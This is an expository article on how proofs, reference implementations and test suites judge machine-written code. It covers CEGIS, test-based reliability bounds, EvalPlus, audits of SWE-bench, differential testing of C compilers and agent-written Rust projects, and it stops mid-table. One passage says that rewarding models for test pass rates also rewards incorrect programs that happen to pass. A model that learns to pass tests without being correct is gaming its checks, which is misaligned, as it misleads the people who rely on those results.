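# Proofs, Reference Implementations and Test Suites as Correctness Oracles for Automated Program Synthesis

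## What a correctness oracle is and where automated programming uses one

Program synthesis is the task of automatically finding a program that satisfies a user's intent, expressed as constraints (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017). In the early deductive systems described in their survey, *Program Synthesis*, a theorem prover built a proof of the user's specification and the system extracted a program from the proof, so the program was correct by construction. This required a complete formal specification, which was often as hard to write as the program itself. Researchers then turned to methods that search for a program consistent with a few examples, and large language models now write code directly from a description in English. Both approaches are more convenient than deduction, but they lose its guarantee of correctness. Mukherjee, Lu and Delaware (2024), in *LLM-Assisted Synthesis of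 High-Assurance C Programs*, point out that tools based on language models guarantee nothing about how the resulting program behaves and leave the user to check it.

The generator is the system that writes the program. It can be a search procedure, a language model, or an agent that edits files and runs commands. A specification is a statement of what the program must do. It can be a sentence of English, a handful of input-output examples, a logical formula, or another program, and it is formal if it is written in a logic that a machine can check. An oracle is any procedure for judging whether a program, or one of its outputs, is correct.

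A small example makes these terms concrete: a function that returns the largest element of a non-empty array of integers. For an array $a$ and a result $r$, the formal specification is

$$(\exists i.\ a[i] = r)\ \land\ (\forall j.\ a[j] \le r)$$

In words, the result occurs in the array, and no element exceeds it. Both conditions are necessary. Without the first, a function that always returned the largest integer the machine can hold would satisfy the specification.

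A test would run the function on a chosen array, such as [3, 7, 5], and compare the result with 7. A reference implementation, which is an existing program whose behaviour serves as the standard, would run on the same arrays as the new function, and any difference between the outputs would need an explanation. A machine-checked proof, in which software verifies each step of reasoning, would establish that the formula holds for every non-empty array. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University distinguish specifications that produce the desired output, as an older maximum function does, from specifications that only check a proposed pair of input and output, as the formula above does.

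### The generate-and-check loop

Most synthesis systems run a loop in which a generator proposes a candidate program and an oracle checks it. If the oracle accepts the program, the system returns it. Otherwise, the generator tries again, using any information that came with the rejection, until a candidate passes or the budget runs out.

The classic version is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia (2021), in *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles*, write the problem it solves as $\exists f\, \forall x\ \phi$: find a function $f$ such that the condition $\phi$ holds for every input $x$. The generator works on the "there exists" and the oracle on the "for every". The oracle is often an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. It looks for an input on which the candidate breaks the specification, and any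 input it finds goes back to the generator, which must handle that input correctly from then on. For the maximum function, a run might go like this:

| Candidate | Counterexample | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return the first element | [1, 2] | Returns 1 instead of 2 |
| Return the last element | [2, 1] | Returns 1 instead of 2 |
| Start from 0 and keep the larger value at each element | [−1] | Returns 0, which is not in the array |
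| Start from the first element and keep the larger value at each element | None | Nothing |

The candidate that starts from 0 is correct on every array that contains a positive number or a zero, so a test suite made only of such arrays would have accepted it and ended the synthesis loop one step too early. Loops over arrays of arbitrary length are hard for the solver, however, so a practical oracle may search only arrays up to some fixed size, and its acceptance then covers only those arrays.

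The loop is much the same when it uses language models. SynVer, built by Mukherjee and colleagues, takes a function's signature, its formal specification, an English description and a couple of examples. One language model writes a C function, and SynVer checks that it compiles, contains no loops and calls only functions that have specifications. If a check fails, SynVer puts the reason into a new prompt and the model tries again. If the function passes, a second model suggests up to five proof steps at a time, and Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs, processes them. This stage ends with a complete proof or, if the budget runs out first, a partial one that doesn't show whether the function meets its specification.

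A maximum is ordinarily computed with a loop. Because SynVer doesn't allow loops, it would reject such a function even if it were correct and request a recursive one. Mukherjee and colleagues accept this because a proof about a loop needs an extra statement that is true on every pass, and a person normally has to supply it.

### Four places where an oracle can stand

In the runs above, the oracle guides a search, so the information in a rejection matters as much as the verdict. The space of programs is too large to search blindly. Gulwani and colleagues reported in 2017 that a leading search technique could explore a space of $10^{79}$ programs, while finding an expert's implementation of MD5, a standard hash function, would mean exploring $10^{5943}$. A counterexample narrows the search by ruling out every program that mishandles that input. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*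 (2015) defines the CEGIS oracle as a mapping from the exchange so far and the current candidate to a pair consisting of an example of the desired behaviour and a counterexample to the candidate, either of which may be empty.

Programs other than logical engines can also serve as guiding oracles. Polgreen and colleagues let their solver, Delphi, call outside programs that it can run but not inspect. One of their problems is to find three primes whose product is 76. CVC4, an established solver, failed when the formula defined primes with a recursive function. Delphi solved the problem in under a second by calling an external program that checks whether a number is prime.

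An oracle can also choose among finished candidates. A language model can write dozens of programs for one task, and a test run then discards the ones that fail. But a thin specification leaves too many candidates. Gulwani and colleagues give the example of FlashFill, the Microsoft Excel feature that learns text transformations from examples. A single example that turns "John Smith" into "Smith, J." may be consistent with millions of programs, most of which don't do what the user intended. An input on which the remaining candidates' outputs differ can narrow the choice, provided that a person or some other source can identify the right output. The last three candidates in the table all return 7 for [3, 7], so that array can't distinguish them. Testing [7, 3] reveals the error in the one that returns the last element, and testing [−4] reveals the error in the one that starts from 0.

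Oracles are increasingly used as rewards for training language models. The model writes a program, the oracle checks it, and the verdict becomes a number, for instance 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like the high-scoring ones. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, a 2026 preprint, note that developers increasingly train models to maximise the share of tests their code passes. They see a structural risk in this, because every correct program passes a finite test suite but so do some incorrect ones, and the reward does not distinguish between them. An error in the reward can affect everything the model writes afterwards, whereas an error in a release check lets through one bad program.

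Finally, an oracle can decide whether a program is released. A yes or no is enough for this, but only users are left to catch a mistake. In SynVer, the compiler and coding rules guide the search, and the Rocq proof decides on release. Separating these roles is sound design. If one fixed test suite does both, passing it at the end adds no evidence, because the search would not have stopped on a program that failed it.

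### The oracle problem

All of this assumes that an oracle is available, but it is often hard to know what a program should have returned. Software testers faced this problem long before anyone asked a language model for code. The term "test oracle" seems to go back to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Thirty years later, Howden defined it as a means of determining whether a program's output or behaviour is correct.

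In *On Testing Nontestable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker observed that some programs exist "in order to determine the answer in the first place", so there is no known answer to check their output against. Examples include a simulation of a new aircraft wing and a search for the largest prime below some enormous bound. According to Howden, she suggested writing a second program in such cases, possibly a simpler and slower one, and comparing the results.

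Barr, Harman and colleagues found the imbalance still in place in their 2015 survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. Researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, with considerable success, but none of that work addressed whether the resulting outputs were right. The survey sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by how correctness is judged. In 317 of them, the basis is a formal specification, and in 245 it is another source, such as documentation or another version of the program. Another 76 rely on faults that are obvious without a specification, such as crashes. The remaining 56 deal with having no automatic oracle, so a person has to judge the output. Barr and colleagues wrote that this last situation was the normal one for most testing in industry.

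An oracle can be useful without supplying the right answer. The software-testing site DevelopSense, drawing on Weyuker, gives the example of a cosine function. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 is wrong whatever the true value is. Howden calls this kind of check a necessity oracle, which can show that an output is wrong but not that it is right. A sufficiency oracle can confirm some correct outputs but cannot judge the rest. For a function that returns the maximum of an array, "the result is at least as large as the first element" is a necessity check, and "if the array has one element, the result is that element" is a sufficiency check that confirms the answer only for one-element arrays.

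Howden tried the idea on a program that totals financial records by account and that sometimes carried one account's subtotal over into the next. He built a second version of the program as a complete oracle, and a necessity oracle that only compared the number of reports in the output with the expected number. The count exposed the bug easily, and he judged it simpler, cheaper and more effective than the second program for cases like this. One bug in one program is weak evidence that partial oracles are generally preferable, but it shows that one can suffice when the error affects something easy to count.

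### What an acceptance is worth

An oracle can err by passing a wrong program (a false acceptance) or by failing a correct one (a false rejection). Researchers name these errors inconsistently. In *OASIs*, a tool for improving test oracles, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues call a fault that the oracle misses a "false negative". Amrollahi and colleagues call a wrong program that passes its tests a "false positive", though it is the same kind of error.

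Barr and colleagues define soundness and completeness relative to a "ground truth", an imagined oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. These definitions apply to individual runs of a program, and much of the difficulty comes from extending them to whole programs. Comparing an output with the known maximum of [3, 7, 5] is a sound check of that run, but a suite of a thousand such checks can still accept a wrong program if none of its inputs exposes the error. The workable standard for a whole program is its written specification, so a sound oracle never accepts a program that violates its specification. The specification itself may still not describe what people wanted.

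Coverage is the part of a program's possible behaviour that an oracle examines. Testing tools often use the word instead for the share of code lines that the tests execute. An array of three 64-bit integers can take $2^{192}$ values, so tests cover a tiny fraction of them, while a proof covers them all. An oracle is strong if it makes false acceptance relative to its specification impossible or very rare, and weak otherwise.

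An oracle that is strong in this sense can still reject many correct programs. Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, write solutions to 189 small tasks in Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. For each of the 142 solutions that compiled and passed their tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, up to 50 more to prove it wrong. It proved 29 correct and none wrong, leaving 113 without a verdict. The experiment cannot settle whether all 142 were correct, but if they were, a rule of releasing only proven programs would have rejected 80% of the correct ones. That figure reflects the model's skill at finding proofs more than it reflects proof as a standard, and a better prover would lower it.

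A short calculation shows how the two errors bear on trust. Let $p$ be the share of the generator's candidates that are correct, $a$ the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong candidates that pass) and $b$ the false rejection rate (the share of correct candidates that fail). Correct programs that pass make up $p(1-b)$ of all candidates, and wrong programs that pass make up $(1-p)a$. The probability that an accepted program is correct is therefore

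$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)a}$$

If $p = 0.5$, $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0$, then out of 1,000 candidates, all 500 correct ones pass, along with 10 of the 500 wrong ones. An accepted program is then correct with probability 500/510, or about 98%.

The same result is easier to reason about as odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is correct by $(1-b)/a$, in this case by 50, so even odds become 50 to 1. The starting odds depend on the generator and the task, so a program accepted by the same oracle is less likely to be correct on a hard task, where correct candidates are scarce. False rejections affect this probability much less than false acceptances do. If $b$ rises from 0 to 0.2, the probability falls only from 98.0% to 97.6%, although the oracle rejects a fifth of the correct programs. If $a$ is exactly zero, every accepted program meets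 its specification, however poor the generator and however many correct programs the oracle rejects.

The weak point of the formula is the false acceptance rate $a$, because it depends as much on which mistakes the generator tends to make as on the oracle. Suppose a test suite for the maximum function includes many arrays, in every order, but only of positive numbers. If the generator's typical mistake is to return the last element, the suite's false acceptance rate is close to zero. The rate is 100% if the typical mistake is to start the running maximum at 0, since that error only affects arrays whose elements are all negative.

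## Test suites: what a pass shows and what it leaves open

A test runs a program on an input and compares its output with an expected output. For the maximum function, one test might be [3, 1, 2] → 3. A correct function passes it, but so does a function that always returns the first element, because the largest element comes first in this array. If the expected output is right, a failure proves the program wrong, but a pass shows only that the program is correct on this array. Any conclusion about untested arrays needs a further argument, which is usually statistical, although some systems turn a test into a general statement and prove it.

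The expected output and the comparison can also be wrong. A person has to work out the expected output or copy it from a program they trust. A comparison of printed text would fail a function that prints 3.0 instead of 3, whether or not the difference matters.

### What a run of passes shows

Suppose a program fails on a share $\theta$ of the inputs it meets in real use, and a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from that same use. Each test passes with probability $1-\theta$, so all $n$ pass with probability $(1-\theta)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that could plausibly hide behind a clean run, set this probability to 5% and solve for $\theta$:

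$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-\theta) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; \theta \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses $\ln(1-\theta) \approx -\theta$, which is accurate when $\theta$ is small. If the true failure rate were above $3/n$, at least one of the $n$ tests would have failed with a probability of about 95% or more. If a thousand tests all pass, the failure rate is therefore below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.03% takes ten thousand passing tests.

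A program within this bound can still contain a bug. Amrollahi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 random tests miss a bug affecting one input in 10,000 about 90% of the time. The probability that the failure rate is low also depends on what one believed before testing, so 95% confidence does not mean that this probability is 95%. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine such prior beliefs with random test results. For example, if every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected failure rate after $n$ tests without a failure is $1/(n+2)$, or about 0.1% for 1,000 tests.

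The calculation depends on where the inputs come from. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, stresses that tests must be statistically representative of operational use, and that a reliability figure describes a program in one particular environment. Hand-written tests are rarely representative, because their author chooses inputs that look interesting or are easy to work out by hand, regardless of how often such inputs occur. The inputs also tend to resemble one another, so the hundredth adds less information than an independent draw would.

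A pass is also harder to interpret if the programmer used the tests for debugging. A repair can introduce a new bug, so Littlewood recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since the last repair. A final pass on the suite that guided a synthesis loop adds no evidence, even if the generator did not exploit the tests, so the $3/n$ bound requires inputs that played no part in the search.

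Hand-picked tests may still be better at finding bugs. The single array [−1] exposes a function that starts its running maximum at 0, while random arrays of mostly positive numbers could miss the error for a long time. Partition testing is a more systematic approach that divides the possible inputs into classes and tests each class. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found that it generally has little advantage over random sampling but is more valuable when the classes closely match the failures a tester expects. Arrays with only negative elements form such a class, though only someone who already suspects the mistake is likely to think of it.

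### Failure rates too low to test

Statistical testing works for modest reliability requirements. A nuclear reactor's protection system acts only on demand, and according to Littlewood, the software-based one at Britain's Sizewell B plant must fail no more than once per 1,000 demands. By the $3/n$ rule, 3,000 realistic simulated demands without a failure would support the claim that the system meets this requirement, with 95% confidence.

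Aircraft control software has a far stricter requirement. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have a $10^{-9}$ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours. Testing one copy until its first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years, and the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. If the software processes ten inputs a second, it must fail on less than a fraction of about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ of them. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this takes roughly $10^{15}$ tests without a failure, or 3.4 million years at normal speed.

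Extrapolating from the debugging record does not make testing short enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to surface early, so those that remain are hard to find, and each repair improves reliability less than the one before. In the IBM data that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults would each appear roughly once in 5,000 years of operation.

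According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

These limits depend on how long each test takes and how many inputs the program handles in service, so they are less severe for some software. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing could demonstrate the same reliability for a system that receives one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. For a maximum function, three billion tests without a failure would indicate a failure rate per call below $10^{-9}$, and they would take only 50 minutes at a million tests a second. But the tester also needs a way to check three billion outputs. For the maximum function, the formal specification provides one, as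 in property-based testing, which checks a general condition on generated inputs instead of a list of answers. The tester must also know how the program is used well enough to generate rare inputs as often as they occur in practice.

### Coverage and mutation

Since most suites don't sample real use, developers need other ways to judge how thorough a suite is. Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests execute, while the stricter branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, so the tests must make every condition both true and false. The faulty maximum function that starts from 0 shows the weakness of both measures:

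```
best = 0
for x in a:
    if x > best:
        best = x
return best
```

Every line runs on [3, 1, 2]. The condition is true for 3 and false for 1 and 2, and the loop both repeats and ends. This one test therefore achieves 100% line and branch coverage, and the program passes it yet returns 0 for [−1]. A test cannot catch an error in code that it never runs, so low coverage shows where errors could go unnoticed. High coverage shows only that the code ran, and it cannot detect code that the programmer forgot to write.

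A bug in the binary search in Java's standard library persisted for nearly a decade because, as Amrollahi and colleagues explain, the test arrays were never large enough to trigger it. The code found the midpoint of a range by adding two positions and halving the sum, and on very large arrays the sum exceeded the largest integer the variable could hold. Every search of a non-empty array runs that line, so almost any test would have covered it without exposing the bug.

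Mutation testing measures whether a suite notices errors. A tool makes many copies of a program, plants one small fault in each copy (a mutant), and counts how many of the mutants fail at least one test. Here are four mutants of the correct maximum function, which starts from the first element and keeps the larger value at each step:

| Planted change | Output for [3, 1, 2] | An array that exposes it |
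|---|---|---|
| Keep the smaller value instead of the larger | 1 | [3, 1, 2] |
| Skip the loop and return the first element | 3 | [1, 2] |
| Start from 0 instead of the first element | 3 | [−1] |
| Replace "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" | 3 | None |

The test that achieved full coverage catches only one of the three harmful changes. Adding [1, 2] and [−1] catches the other two. No array exposes the change to "greater than or equal to", because replacing a value with an equal one makes no difference. Such harmless mutants lower the score of even a perfect suite, and a person often has to identify them. Mutation testing also assumes that suites which catch small planted faults will catch a generator's real mistakes.

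### How fuller suites changed the scores

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks that was then a standard measure of how well language models write code. The paper's tool, EvalPlus, raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1. For each task, ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs, and a program produced many more by making small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus discarded inputs that the task didn't allow and ran the rest through both the evaluated model's code and a reference solution. Any difference in output counted as a failure.

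With the new tests added, the share of tasks that GPT-4 solved fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. The tests exposed, for example, an error in a function ChatGPT had written to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The function sorted the elements correctly but then converted the result to a set, which in Python doesn't preserve order. On the original inputs, the elements happened to come out sorted anyway. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests also overtook it on the expanded ones.

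These scores also give a rough false acceptance rate for the original suite. GPT-4 submitted one program per task, of which 145 passed the original tests and 125 passed the fuller ones. Of the 39 programs now known to be wrong, the original suite had accepted 20, or 51%. The rate was 16 of 60, or 27%, for ChatGPT and 8 of 116, or 7%, for StarCoder, a weaker model. The true rates may be higher, because 764 tests can miss errors too. All three models were tested on the same suite, so the difference comes from their programs. A weak model probably makes more gross errors, which almost any test exposes, while a strong model's remaining errors are more often in unusual cases. A suite that catches most wrong programs from one generation of models can therefore miss many from the next.

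Liu and colleagues then looked for smaller suites that would work as well as the full one. They kept the original tests and added only enough new ones to preserve a property of the full suite. One small suite covered the same branches, another caught the same mutants, and a third caught the same wrong programs by other language models. Each averaged 11 to 14 tests per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model appeared to solve, so a lower figure means the suite caught more errors.

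| Suite | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 88.4 | 73.2 | 34.1 |
| Same branches | 86.0 | 71.3 | 32.9 |
| Same mutants | 82.9 | 69.5 | 32.9 |
| Same wrong programs by other models | 78.7 | 65.2 | 29.3 |
| Full suite | 76.2 | 63.4 | 29.3 |

The full suite lowered GPT-4's score by 12.2 points. The minimal suite that preserved branch coverage lowered it by 2.4 points, and the one that preserved mutant detection lowered it by 5.5. This agrees with earlier research, cited by Liu and colleagues, that found mutation testing a much better measure of a suite's quality than coverage. But the advantage is clear only for the two strongest models, with little or no difference for most of the others, including StarCoder. The suite that targeted real mistakes by other models did better than either, lowering GPT-4's score by 9.7 points. The experiment used short functions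 and deliberately minimal suites, so it doesn't settle how coverage and mutation scores compare for large projects.

Liu and colleagues also found that 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions were defective. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases and three were too slow. One defective solution, which checked whether a date was valid, rejected the 31st of every month because it was missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests exposed this. If a test for 31 December had taken its expected output from that solution, it would have failed correct programs and passed any that shared the mistake.

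### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Changes to a large project are harder to test than isolated functions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench, the main benchmark for such changes, which was released in 2023. Its tasks come from resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a change to the code). Some hidden tests fail on the old code and should pass once the patch resolves the issue. Others pass on the old code and should still pass; if they do, the patch hasn't broken anything those tests examine. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks that engineers screened for fairness in 2024.

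Amrollahi and colleagues cite a 2024 audit, SWE-Bench+, that flagged 55.36% of the passing patches it examined as suspicious, though not necessarily wrong. They also studied six bugs that developers of SWE-bench projects had merged and later fixed. In each case, the project's tests could not distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code. The six bugs show that such errors occur, but not how often, because Amrollahi and colleagues selected them.

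For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

Maintainers are an imperfect oracle. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore expressed each model's merge rate as a share of that 68%, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

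That gap is larger than the share of patches that passed the tests but behaved wrongly. Some rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests had falsely accepted them. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which behavioural tests don't check. METR also used a looser standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores, which suggests that not all the objections were about minor flaws.

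The models had a single attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review, and METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce mergeable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for later models. The study does show that a test score is a poor estimate of how many patches a project could use without revision.

### Correct programs that fail

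The remaining 31 patches in METR's study had failed the tests. They covered 27 issues, and the maintainers accepted a patch for only one of them. That suggests false rejection is uncommon, but with so few issues the true share could be nearly a fifth.

In an audit of SWE-bench Verified published in February 2026, OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or task description for a much higher share of tasks, 59.4%. The share is higher because the audit covered only the 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and unfair tests were most likely among these. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

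In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests depended on implementation details that the description didn't require. One task asked for an improvement to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct patch without a function of that name failed before the tests could check any results. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. One such task came from a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three. Another 5.1% of tasks had miscellaneous flaws.

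The 59.4% applies only to a hard subset of the benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, but the full share may be higher because OpenAI left 362 tasks unaudited. Epoch AI, a research institute, was confident in a lower estimate of 5% to 10%, partly because the benchmark includes only issues whose fixes maintainers had merged. A merge is good evidence that a fix is correct, but a test can accept the merged fix and still reject other correct ones.

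The difference between METR's one issue in 27 and OpenAI's 59.4% is less puzzling than it looks. With $p$ again as the share of candidates that are correct, $a$ as the false acceptance rate and $b$ as the false rejection rate, the probability that a rejected program is in fact correct is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{pb}{pb + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

If a test suite passes 2% of incorrect programs ($a = 0.02$) and rejects 5% of correct ones ($b = 0.05$), the share of rejected programs that are actually correct rises from about 5% when half of the candidates are correct to 49% when 95% are. As models improve, a growing share of their recorded failures therefore comes from faulty tests. Selecting the tasks that a strong model keeps failing concentrates those faulty tests further.

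Unfair tests also make passes less informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. On a task like this, a pass is better evidence that the model saw the project during training than that it can solve the problem.

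In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents that could run the code investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, classifying 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently of the agents and classified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the counts omit any flaws there.

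Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too weak rather than too strict, so an incomplete patch could pass. This was the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. OpenAI says much of the trouble arose because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the project's maintainers. They had no reason to allow for a different solution from someone who had read only the issue.

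## Reference implementations: checking new code against old

A person has to supply the expected output of every hand-written test, which limits the size of a test suite. EvalPlus avoided that limit by comparing each model's code with a reference solution. This method, called differential testing, works with any older program that does the same job. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes its use at Google, where engineers run two versions of the same software on the same input.

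### From a random input to a bug report

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes differential testing, which McKeeman had used for several years on C compilers at DIGITAL, a computer manufacturer. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. If two compilers translate a program correctly, both translations should print the same output, so a tester can compare the outputs without knowing the correct one.

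The process starts with generating inputs. Random characters make poor tests because a compiler rejects them before most of its code has run. McKeeman's generator built C programs from grammar rules, choosing among the rules at random with set probabilities. He graded inputs on seven levels, from strings of characters up to valid programs that resembled real ones. Inputs at the higher levels reached deeper parts of the compiler, but even those at the low levels exposed bugs, such as one compiler's crash on the number `1E1000`.

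A test harness then runs each input through every compiler. A compiler crash is a bug regardless of what the other compilers do. If all the compiled programs finish but print different outputs, the harness keeps the input for investigation. The outputs agree for nearly all inputs, and the harness discards those.

The surviving inputs were typically 500 to 600 lines long, more than a developer would want to read. A reducer shortened them by trying 23 kinds of change, such as deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1. After each change it reran the test, and it undid the change if the failure had disappeared. It stopped when a full round of attempts changed nothing, usually with only a few lines left. One reduction could take more than 10,000 compilations. For the maximum function that starts from 0, the same procedure might begin with [−52, −7, −310], drop elements until only [−52]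 remained, and then shrink it to [−1].

Finally, someone has to decide which program, if any, is wrong. Some differences are legitimate, because the C standard leaves the result of certain operations open. McKeeman therefore regenerated each suspicious program with a check around every arithmetic operation, and discarded it if a check found a violation of the standard. If the input is valid and has only one right answer, at least one compiler is wrong. A third compiler can then break the tie by majority vote, or a person can consult the standard. Most of the bugs found at DIGITAL were in the compilers used for comparison.

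The reference provides an expected output for any input, but the tester still learns only about the inputs tried. The $3/n$ rule also applies, but it limits only how often the outputs differ on generated inputs, which may differ greatly from those in real use. Suppose the generator fills arrays with random 64-bit integers, half of which are negative. The function that starts from 0 is wrong only when every element is negative, which has probability $2^{-k}$ for an array of $k$ elements. With three elements, one array in eight exposes the bug. With 50 elements, finding it would take about 36 years on average at a million tests a second. A good generator therefore varies array length.

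No algorithm can replace this sampling in every case. As *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) points out, finding an input on which two programs differ is undecidable in general, so any automatic analysis must sometimes miss differences, report false ones or give no answer.

### What random programs revealed about C compilers

The largest early demonstration was *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011). Their generator, Csmith, writes random C programs that end by printing a checksum, a single number computed from the program's global variables. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. One version of GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, mistranslated a comparison of 1 with 255 so that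 1 was treated as larger.

Most of the difficulty lay in generating programs with only one correct meaning. The C standard of the time listed 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which a compiler may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, for which it may choose among several results. Csmith avoids some of these by the way it builds programs. It avoids others by analysing the code as it generates it, or by adding run-time checks, such as one that prevents a sum from exceeding the largest integer. Without these precautions, so many differences between compilers' results would have been false alarms that the real bugs would have been hard to find.

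Majority voting worked well for Yang and colleagues, who never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. Other experiments, however, have found independently written programs that fail together. Yang and colleagues suggest that compilers represent code internally in different enough ways that their bugs differ too. If every compiler did make the same mistake, comparing their outputs would not reveal it.

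Adding the random programs to GCC's and LLVM's own test suites barely increased the share of the compilers' code that was executed, but the programs exposed bugs the suites had missed. (LLVM is the other main open-source compiler project and includes the C compiler Clang.)

CompCert did much better than the other compilers. Its developers had written machine-checked proofs that its central stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith still found errors in it, but in parts that the proofs didn't cover. Six came from the unproved front end, which reads the C source. In one case, CompCert translated a comparison of −1 with a value of 0 or 1 as if the numbers were unsigned, which turned −1 into a huge number and reversed the result. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the size limit on a 16-bit field. CompCert then produced values too large for the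 field, and the assembler, which converts the compiler's output to machine code, rejected them. Csmith also found a handful of crashes.

Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, CompCert's developers had extended the proved portion, and about six CPU-years of testing had found no wrong translations in the version then under development. The contrast with the other compilers is strong evidence for the proofs, but the tests covered only what Csmith could generate, which at the time excluded floating-point numbers, recursion and dynamic memory.

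A long run without a failure doesn't show that no bugs remain. According to Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), other techniques found many bugs in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had apparently stopped finding any. A generator's biases can keep it from reaching parts of a compiler, so it may stop finding bugs while many remain.

### Three large programs written by agents

In 2026, developers used existing programs and their test suites to check far larger amounts of machine-written code. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler from scratch. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports the translation of Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the language Zig. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes the translation of part of the Ladybird web browser's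 JavaScript engine from C++. All three projects produced Rust code. Rust is a language designed to prevent common memory errors.

| Project | Size of the new code | Time and cost | What did the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's C compiler | 100,000 lines | Two weeks, just under $20,000 | Test suites, with GCC to locate errors |
| Bun | About 1 million lines added | 11 days, about $165,000 | Bun's test suite, with agents comparing old and new source code |
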